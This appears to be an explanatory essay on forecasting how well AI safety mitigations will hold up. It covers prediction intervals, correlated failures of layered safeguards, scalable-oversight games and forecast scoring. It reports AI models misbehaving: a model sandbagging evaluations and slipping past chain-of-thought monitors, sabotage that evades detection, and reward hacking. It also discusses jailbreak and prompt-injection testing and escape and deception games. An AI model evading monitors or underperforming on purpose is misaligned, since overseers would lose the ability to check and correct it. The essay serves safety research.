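The line, along which the failure rate halves with each generation, seems to fit well, but the three points might lie close to it by luck. Fitting a line means estimating its height and slope, so three points leave one degree of freedom, meaning a single independent piece of information about how far results usually stray from the line.

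A 95% prediction interval has to allow for this. In natural logarithms, the estimated scatter around the line is 0.23, which gives a standard error of 0.43 for a forecast one generation ahead. With one degree of freedom, the interval extends 12.7 standard errors each way, so the forecast could be off by a factor of about 230 in either direction. The interval runs from about 0.004% to over 200%. A failure rate can't exceed 100%, so the data put no useful upper limit on the next model's failures. Even a formula that keeps the rate below 100% would give an upper limit of about 76%.

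The central forecast also depends on the method. A straight line through the percentages themselves would give a failure rate of −1.7%, which is impossible. A developer who expected the latest improvement to repeat would forecast another fall of a third, to 1.3%.

Results from more model generations would narrow the interval a lot. With five results and the same scatter, the multiplier would fall from 12.7 to 3.2, and the interval would run from about a third to three times the forecast. This assumes that the developer can give all five models the same test and that the test measures the same thing in each.

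Developers keep changing their tests. OpenAI warns in the GPT-6 Astra system card that readers generally shouldn't compare its scores directly with those in earlier cards, because the policies, graders and data have changed. OpenAI has also retired two older tests of prompt injection, an attack that uses text from a web page or other outside source to redirect the model, because recent models score too well on them to be told apart.

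Even when a developer runs the same test on old and new models, the comparison may be unfair. OpenAI built its fixed set of jailbreak prompts by attacking earlier models, and says it therefore expects those models to score lower. A set built to defeat Astra might have shown a much smaller improvement. But OpenAI also tested the models with attackers that adapted to each model's replies, and Astra still did better than its predecessors.

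Progress can also be far less steady than in the invented example. On one prompt-injection test, OpenAI reports that robustness rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so failures fell about eighteenfold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. It would be rash to expect another eighteenfold fall in the next generation, but we can't predict from this result what will happen instead.

### Early signs during training

A developer can learn something about a model before it is finished by training smaller versions or by testing checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training.

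Researchers have mostly used these methods to forecast capabilities. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes one approach, in which researchers give small models extra training on a task and measure how much sooner an ability appears as they add more training data. From this pattern, they can predict whether the ability will appear in models trained with up to four times as much computing power. If computing power triples each year, as in Anthropic's illustration, they can forecast about 15 months ahead. If algorithms also become three times as efficient each year, they can forecast less than eight months ahead.

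This kind of forecast can show what a mitigation will have to deal with, but not how well it will work. Refusal training usually comes late, so a partly trained model may have no refusals to test. The developer could apply a trial version of the training to a checkpoint, but would then have to assume that the finished model will respond the same way.

One result in the survey is closer to a mitigation forecast. Researchers used measurements taken during training to predict reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without giving users what they want. Their method had an AUC of 0.82, meaning that, given one case that led to reward hacking and one that didn't, it would rank the first as riskier 82% of the time. This could help a developer decide which training runs to inspect, but it doesn't estimate how often the finished model will misbehave.

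Abilities that appear suddenly are a problem for all these forecasts, though some apparent jumps come from how researchers score their tests. Suppose a model must get ten steps right to evade a control. If its success rate on each step rises from 60% to 80% and then to 95%, its chance of completing all ten rises from 0.6% to 11% and then to 60%. A developer who counted only completed evasions would see a sudden danger, but scoring the individual steps too would have given some warning. Better scoring can't remove every jump, because researchers have also found sharp changes in measures that can rise gradually.

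Changes inside a model sometimes come before changes in its behaviour, so they might give an earlier warning. But nearly all the evidence for this is retrospective. Researchers study an ability in the finished model, find the internal structure behind it, then look for that structure in earlier checkpoints. A developer watching a new model wouldn't know which structure to look for. Repeated training runs usually develop in similar ways, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that some differ substantially, so a forecast from a single run may be wrong even if the method is sound.

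An early sign can still be good enough to act on. In August 2026, OpenAI decided that Astra models might have reached its Critical level of cyber capability. It required its strictest security for work involving them and kept many training and evaluation jobs paused until those jobs met the new standard. It did not first predict how often the new controls would fail. The following month, it confirmed that Astra had reached that level.

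### Changes that break the trend

Extrapolating from a mitigation's past results means assuming that the next model will resemble earlier ones in the ways that matter to that mitigation. A structural break is a change that makes this assumption false. For example, once a model has tools, it may do harm through a series of ordinary-looking commands that a filter tested on written answers would miss. A mitigation can also appear to improve when it hasn't, because the model has become better at recognising tests.

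In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts and reviewed research to study how such breaks could affect people's ability to check what AI systems are doing. AISI's summary, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, reports more than twenty ways current oversight methods could become less effective. Most of these methods work well today, but they depend on features that future models may lack, such as reasoning people can read and internal activity they can interpret.

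The experts disagreed about how likely some of these changes are, such as developers switching to models that reason entirely in their internal states instead of in text. They also disagreed about whether watching and blocking a model's actions would be enough to prevent harm. The answers matter a great deal for a forecast, because losing readable reasoning would remove one layer of protection if action controls are enough, but could remove the layer developers most need if they aren't.

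One of OpenAI's mitigations is to have monitors read a model's chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour. In its *Safety overview* (2026), published when Astra was released in September, OpenAI reported that this was harder with Astra than with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When told to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being caught, and it sometimes got past them during sabotage tasks. According to Forkast, Astra scored 60.9% on a measure of how well a model can control its written reasoning, up from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

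However, the evasions came largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. The company found no evidence that Astra hid reasoning inside innocent-looking text, so it thinks the problem may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Astra was also less likely than its predecessor to break security and safety restrictions, and harder to jailbreak. But The Stack quotes an OpenAI researcher, Tomek Korbak, as saying that he was "deeply worried" by the trend and that this kind of monitoring had no good substitute. He said OpenAI was still investigating the cause.

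A forecaster would have been right to expect Astra to be better behaved and harder to jailbreak, but wrong to assume that monitoring would improve too. Even a better-behaved model can do more undetected harm if the monitor becomes much weaker. Suppose a model attempts sabotage in 10 of every 100,000 tasks and a monitor misses 10% of the attempts, so one goes undetected. If the next model makes half as many attempts but the monitor misses 40% of them, the number that go undetected doubles to two.

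### Shorter steps and safety margins

Developers can reply that they don't need to extrapolate far. If each model is only slightly stronger than the last, they can test their mitigations at every step and leave a safety margin for the next small change. Frequent testing would also reveal a structural break before several generations had passed.

Some researchers hope to extend this by having trusted models oversee slightly stronger ones, which would then oversee the next. *Loss of Oversight* examines how oversight might weaken. An older line of research, including *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), looks for ways to get good behaviour from models that people can't reliably supervise.

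Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to put numbers on the step-by-step approach. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to escape or deceive and the other tries to stop it. They rated both sides with Elo scores, which chess players use to compare their strength. If G is the overseer's score in a game and H is its opponent's, the overseer's chance of winning is

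p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

An overseer 400 points behind in the game wins about one time in eleven. The researchers measured how each side's score changed with a model's general ability, which they estimated from ratings based on people's preferences between chatbots. They assumed that game scores rise in a straight line over some range of ability and are flat below and above it.

They then used the fitted lines to estimate the chance of successfully overseeing a model 400 points ahead in general ability, using the best number of intermediate steps and requiring every step to succeed.

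| Game | Side that gained more from general ability | Chance of successful oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Debate: judging which side is right | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Mafia: finding the hidden killer | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code: finding hidden flaws | Opponent | 10.0% |
| Wargames: preventing a simulated escape | Overseer | 9.4% |

The result for debate is less encouraging than it looks, because a judge who guessed would be right half the time. The trend in Backdoor Code may be too pessimistic, because more capable opponents did better mainly by writing working code more often, not by hiding its flaws better. They can't improve much further this way once nearly all their code works. All the games are also simplified, and the researchers told the models to act deceptively.

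The same equations show when shorter steps help. Suppose a model is 800 points ahead of its trusted overseer in general ability, and each side's game score rises one point for each point of general ability. In one game, equally able models are evenly matched. In another, the rules give the overseer an 800-point advantage over an equally able opponent.

| Number of steps | Evenly matched game | Game favouring the overseer |
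|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 83% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 88% |

Short steps help greatly in the second game but make things worse in the first, because each extra step adds another contest that the overseer will probably lose. A developer therefore benefits from shorter steps only if its oversight method already favours the overseer.

The calculation also multiplies the chances of success at each step as if they were independent. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that real steps may depend on each other, so that errors build up or partly cancel out. For example, if an overseer approves a model with a hidden flaw, that model becomes the next overseer and might miss the same flaw in its successor. Success also has to continue over many generations, and with an 88% chance each time, the chance of succeeding six times in a row is below half.

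Safety margins also depend on assumptions. In the example with falling failure rates, suppose the developer can tolerate a rate of 3%. Its forecast of 0.9% leaves a little more than a threefold margin. That would be just enough if the forecast were based on five past generations, because the upper end of the prediction interval would be about 2.7%, but no margin would be enough if it were based on only three.

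Even a margin based on a long record covers only changes like those in the record. Astra's score for controlling its reasoning was nearly four times its predecessor's, so a threefold margin on the older score would have been too small. A developer that uses a monitor to read a model's reasoning should therefore also check whether the new model's reasoning still reveals misbehaviour. It could run this check on early checkpoints, before relying on the monitor to supervise the finished model.

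## Why are numerical forecasts of mitigations hard to make and check?

Numerical forecasts of mitigations are hard to make because safeguards often fail together, so a developer can't calculate how well several will work in combination from tests of each one alone. The forecasts are hard to check because the worst outcomes happen too rarely for anyone to measure their rate. People can also make a forecast wrong by reacting to it, and the developer that makes a forecast usually grades it too.

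### Safeguards that fail together

Developers usually put safeguards in layers, so that a harmful request has to get past all of them. If three layers each miss 10% of harmful requests and fail independently, 0.1% of requests will get past all three.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows how much the chance of several safety techniques all failing depends on whether their failures are independent. Ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail in one case in ten billion if their failures were independent, but in one case in ten if they always failed together. Dung and Mai compared seven ways of training or designing safer AI systems and tentatively concluded that many share the same weaknesses. Their comparison was theoretical, so it doesn't provide a number to use in a forecast.

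Engineers have dealt with this problem for decades, especially in nuclear power. The most common method is the beta-factor model, which Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, trace to K. N. Fleming in 1975. It divides each layer's failures into independent ones and ones with a shared cause that defeats every layer at once. The shared proportion is β. If three layers each miss a proportion q of harmful requests, the chance that all three miss the same request is roughly

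βq + ((1 − β)q)³

The first term covers shared failures, and the second covers three independent failures at once. If q and β are both 10%, the first term is 1% and the second is about 0.07%. The total is about 1.1%, more than ten times the figure for independent layers.

| Layers, each missing 10% | Shared proportion of failures (β) | Requests that get past all layers |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 0% | 0.10% |
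| Three | 1% | 0.20% |
| Three | 5% | 0.59% |
| Three | 10% | 1.07% |
| Four | 10% | 1.01% |

Adding a fourth layer barely helps when β is 10%, because a shared cause makes that layer fail too. Halving β helps much more. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on experience at the Large Hadron Collider, recommends protections that rely on different measurements, technologies or power sources, because these are less likely to share a weakness.

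To use the formula, a developer needs a value for β, which Rausand and Lundteigen say can come from expert judgement, checklists or operating data. One checklist, in the industrial safety standard IEC 61508, has 37 questions on topics such as physical separation and staff training. It gives values of 1–10% for sensors and the devices they control, and 0.5–5% for the logic units between them. Critics say the scores seem arbitrary. Even if the checklist works for valves and pressure sensors, there is little reason to expect the same values for AI classifiers.

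Software may be a closer comparison. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programmers wrote separate versions of the same program. The versions failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. A few kinds of mistake caused most of these shared failures.

### Measured dependence between AI safeguards

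Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often safeguards for AI agents fail together. These safeguards check each action before it happens, to stop an agent from doing things like deleting a database or publishing a password. Yang tested a set of 174 fixed rules, which look for patterns in the text of the proposed action, and four language models acting as judges. The test included 560 actions that the safeguards should have blocked.

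| Pair of safeguards | Each alone misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two language-model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The two-layer version of the beta-factor formula gives a β of about 46% for the two judges, far above the checklist's 10% maximum. Adding judges from other companies didn't clearly help.

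Some actions may be hard for any judge to recognise as harmful. Yang estimated that this explained 32% to 62% of the excess joint failures, depending on the method. The cause of the excess affects whether the same β would apply to a different set of actions, though it doesn't change how many harmful actions got through in this test.

The rules and the judge failed together about as often as they would if their failures were independent. But that result is based on seven joint misses, and Yang says the study did not establish independence. The study also had no attacker trying to evade the safeguards, and someone who knew the rules could write actions that matched none of them.

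Yang also found that improving one layer may not improve the whole system. An extra set of rules cut the rule layer's miss rate by a fifth, but it caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed. A developer who updated its forecast using the rule layer's score alone would have wrongly predicted that the whole system would improve.

AI judges may also come to share more of their mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable language models make more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer. If this trend continues, a β measured on today's judges will be too low for the next generation, even if each new judge is more accurate.

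A developer with test results for two layers can skip β and use the correlation between their failures. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula. If the layers miss proportions p₁ and p₂ of the same inputs, and ρ is the correlation, the chance that both miss is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

For two layers that each miss 10%, a correlation of 0.4 gives 4.6%, compared with 1% for independent layers.

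This formula is exact only when both layers check the same input side by side. In a real system, one layer may alter a request before it reaches the next, and an attacker can look for requests that get past the whole system. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested six safeguards on an old, small model. They attacked each safeguard separately and allowed for overlap by counting only the requests that succeeded against all six. From this they estimated that 47% of harmful requests would get past the assembled system, but when they attacked it, 57% did.

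The separate tests also underestimated how often the combined system would refuse harmless requests. With a seventh safeguard added, it refused 83% of a set of them, although the individual results had suggested 60%. These safeguards were much cruder than those a leading developer uses today, so the percentages probably don't apply to current systems. But the tests show that combining safeguards can create failures that no single safeguard has.

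Testing the assembled system avoids most of this uncertainty. A developer still deciding which layers to build has no assembled system to test, so it should at least calculate the result for several plausible values of β. If the plan works only when β is close to zero, the developer needs a different plan.

### Outcomes too rare to count

Suppose a developer forecasts that its safeguards leave a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each year, and ten years pass without one. The chance of this was about 99% if the forecast was right, and still about 90% if the true annual risk was 1%, ten times higher. Ten years without a catastrophe is very weak evidence for the lower figure, and the developer will have replaced its models and safeguards many times by then.

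*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) says that forecasters of existential risk get slow feedback on their accuracy and have few good proxies for long-term outcomes. The same lack of data explains why so many inputs to uplift models are guesses.

Researchers can instead check forecasts of more common events, such as jailbreak reports or, as in deployment simulation, ordinary faults after release. Among other things, they can check whether the forecasts are well calibrated. If they are, about 20% of the events given a 20% chance will happen, for example.

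Calibration alone isn't enough. Suppose three people forecast whether outsiders will find a serious jailbreak in each of ten new safeguards within three months, and outsiders find them in two of the ten. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better.

| Forecaster | Forecast for the two that failed | Forecast for the eight that held | Brier score |
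|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20% | 20% | 0.16 |
| Ben | 60% | 10% | 0.04 |
| Cara | 0% | 0% | 0.20 |

Ana is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help the developer decide which safeguards to fix. Ben's forecasts do help with that, and he gets a much better score. Cara was right about eight of the ten safeguards but has the worst score, because she ruled out failure for the two that failed.

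The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they really believe. If someone thinks an event has probability q but reports p, their expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

Forecasters can change only the last term, which is smallest when p equals q. Someone who believes there is a 20% chance of failure expects a score of 0.16 if they report 20%, and a worse score of about 0.18 if they report 5% to please their employer.

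Other scoring rules can reward dishonesty. If the score were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, the same person would expect a score of 0.32 for reporting 20% and a better score, 0.20, for reporting zero. A company that used this rule would encourage its staff to say that safeguards never fail.

Even with a proper scoring rule, it is hard to tell good forecasts of rare events from bad ones. If the true risk is 1% and someone reports 0.1%, their expected Brier score is only about 0.00008 worse than if they had reported 1%. Chance would hide a difference that small unless there were a very large number of forecasts, but the mistake could matter enormously if the event is a catastrophe.

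A good record of forecasting common events also doesn't show that someone can forecast rare ones. A person could accurately predict how often people seeking prizes will report jailbreaks and still have no idea what a patient, secretive group might do.

The evidence so far doesn't settle how much skill at forecasting short-term events carries over to long-term forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute hoped that its 2022 tournament would help show this, but it had known outcomes for only 38 of the 172 questions when it reported on the forecasters' accuracy. In its later study of the laboratory trial, the 15 most accurate forecasters still disagreed widely about the risk of a large outbreak.

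Proxies are probably better for finding bad forecasters than for identifying good ones. If a developer repeatedly overestimates how long outsiders will take to find a jailbreak, we have good reason to doubt its estimate of catastrophic risk. But a developer that forecasts jailbreaks accurately could still be badly wrong about catastrophic risk.

### Forecasts that change what happens

People may act on a forecast in ways that make it wrong. Suppose a developer publishes a forecast that jailbreaks will take about 40 hours for questions about weapons and five hours for questions about hacking. Undecided attackers may then concentrate on hacking, while the developer's staff may spend the next month strengthening its safeguards against hacking questions. The actual time could be well above or below five hours, even if the forecast was sound when the developer made it.

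Forecasts of mitigations are hard to score because developers may act on them, which can make a useful warning look like a mistake. If a forecaster gives a safeguard an 80% chance of failing, and the developer responds by fixing it so that it holds, the forecaster gets a poor score even though the warning helped. The forecaster could say that the 80% applies only if nobody changes the safeguard, but then there is no outcome to score once the developer fixes it. The developer could keep an unchanged copy and have its red team attack that, but the red team may not behave as real attackers would.

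Keeping the forecast secret until the result is known would stop attackers from reacting to it. But the developer would still know the forecast, and might release the model more widely if the forecast was reassuring.

Attackers can also change their methods without seeing a forecast. The strongest safeguard in Alotaibi and Ahmed's study let through 3% of attempts by one automated attacker and 19% by another, although the second had about a thirtieth of the search budget. A forecast based on the first attacker would have been about six times too low once attackers switched to the second one's method.

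Developers create a similar problem when they keep using the same test set. If they fix every failure it reveals, the safeguard will eventually pass, but partly because they built it to handle those examples. In Yang's study, the fixed rules missed about 6% of harmful actions in two test sets that their developers had used to adjust or patch them, and 52.9% in a third set that the developers hadn't used. Reuse of the test sets may not explain the whole gap, because the third set also covered cloud computing and other subjects that the rules weren't written for. Still, a forecast for a new setting based on the 6% miss rate would have been far too low.

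A test set can give misleading results even if nobody tailors the safeguard to it. Suppose a developer builds 20 versions of a classifier, each with a true miss rate of 5%, and tests them all on the same 200 harmful prompts. Each version misses 10 on average, but by luck the best one will typically miss about five. If the developer picks that version, its reported miss rate will be about 2.5%, half the true rate.

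The solution is to reserve some prompts only for the final measurement. Once the developer has fixed the failures those prompts reveal, it can't reuse them as a new test, so it will need a steady supply of fresh prompts, ideally from people who didn't build the safeguard.

### Who makes and grades the forecast

A developer usually chooses what to forecast, runs the tests, and decides what counts as a failure and what to publish. At each stage, it can make its record look better without saying anything false.

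Yang's study shows how much results can depend on the definition of failure. One of the judges, recorded as GPT-5.5, often referred an action to a person instead of allowing or blocking it. This judge missed 1.4% of harmful actions if referrals count as successes, and 9.8% if they count as misses. Either definition could be reasonable, depending on whether someone is there to check the referrals, but switching between them reversed five of the study's conclusions. A developer who had forecast a 2% miss rate could make that forecast right or wrong by choosing the definition after seeing the results.

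Registering the definitions in advance would prevent this. Yang registered two statistical tests of whether the rules and judges failed independently, but only after seeing earlier results. One test was inconclusive, and the other was too lenient, because it also passed a pair of judges that clearly failed together. Yang reported both problems instead of switching to a test that gave the desired answer.

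Selective publication is hard for outsiders to detect. If seven of a developer's ten forecasts turn out to be too optimistic and it publishes only the other three, its public record will look perfect. To prevent this, the developer would need to give all ten forecasts to an outside body before the results are known.

Few companies have promised much independent scrutiny, even internally. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on involving internal auditors. The median score for having a senior executive dedicated to risk was also 0%, though Anthropic scored 75%.

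Every company also scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Without a defined limit, outsiders can't tell whether a company would consider a forecast risk of 0.1% a year reassuring or a reason to stop. The assessment found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear explanation. It recommends keeping a public log of changes and the reasons for them, which would help outsiders tell sensible revisions from lowered standards.

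California requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, including for models they use internally, and signatories to the European Commission's code must give theirs to the AI Office. Outsiders can use these documents to compare a company's actions with its stated policy, but they can't score its forecasts unless the framework includes numerical ones.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) lists several ways outsiders can already test safeguards, including external red teams, bug bounties and researcher access programmes. It also reports that some organisations use risk forecasts to plan when they will need mitigations. Outside testers could check these forecasts as well as the safeguards if developers gave them dated predictions before testing began. This would take little work compared with the testing itself, though developers might worry about looking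 foolish or giving attackers useful information. Sharing the predictions in confidence could reduce the risk of helping attackers.

An outside reviewer who depends on a developer for access or payment may be reluctant to criticise it, and even a fully independent one can't supply data on catastrophes that haven't happened. Reviewers can still ask which of the developer's assumptions nobody has checked.

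In 2026, several developers found that test environments they had believed to be isolated were not. Their unverified belief was in effect a forecast that a mitigation would work.

Yang caught a much less serious error of this kind by recording which model answered each request. For one of the judges, a different version from the one requested answered 50 of 112 batches, and in 36 of those the record was the only sign of the switch. Without the record, the study would have attributed those answers to the wrong model.
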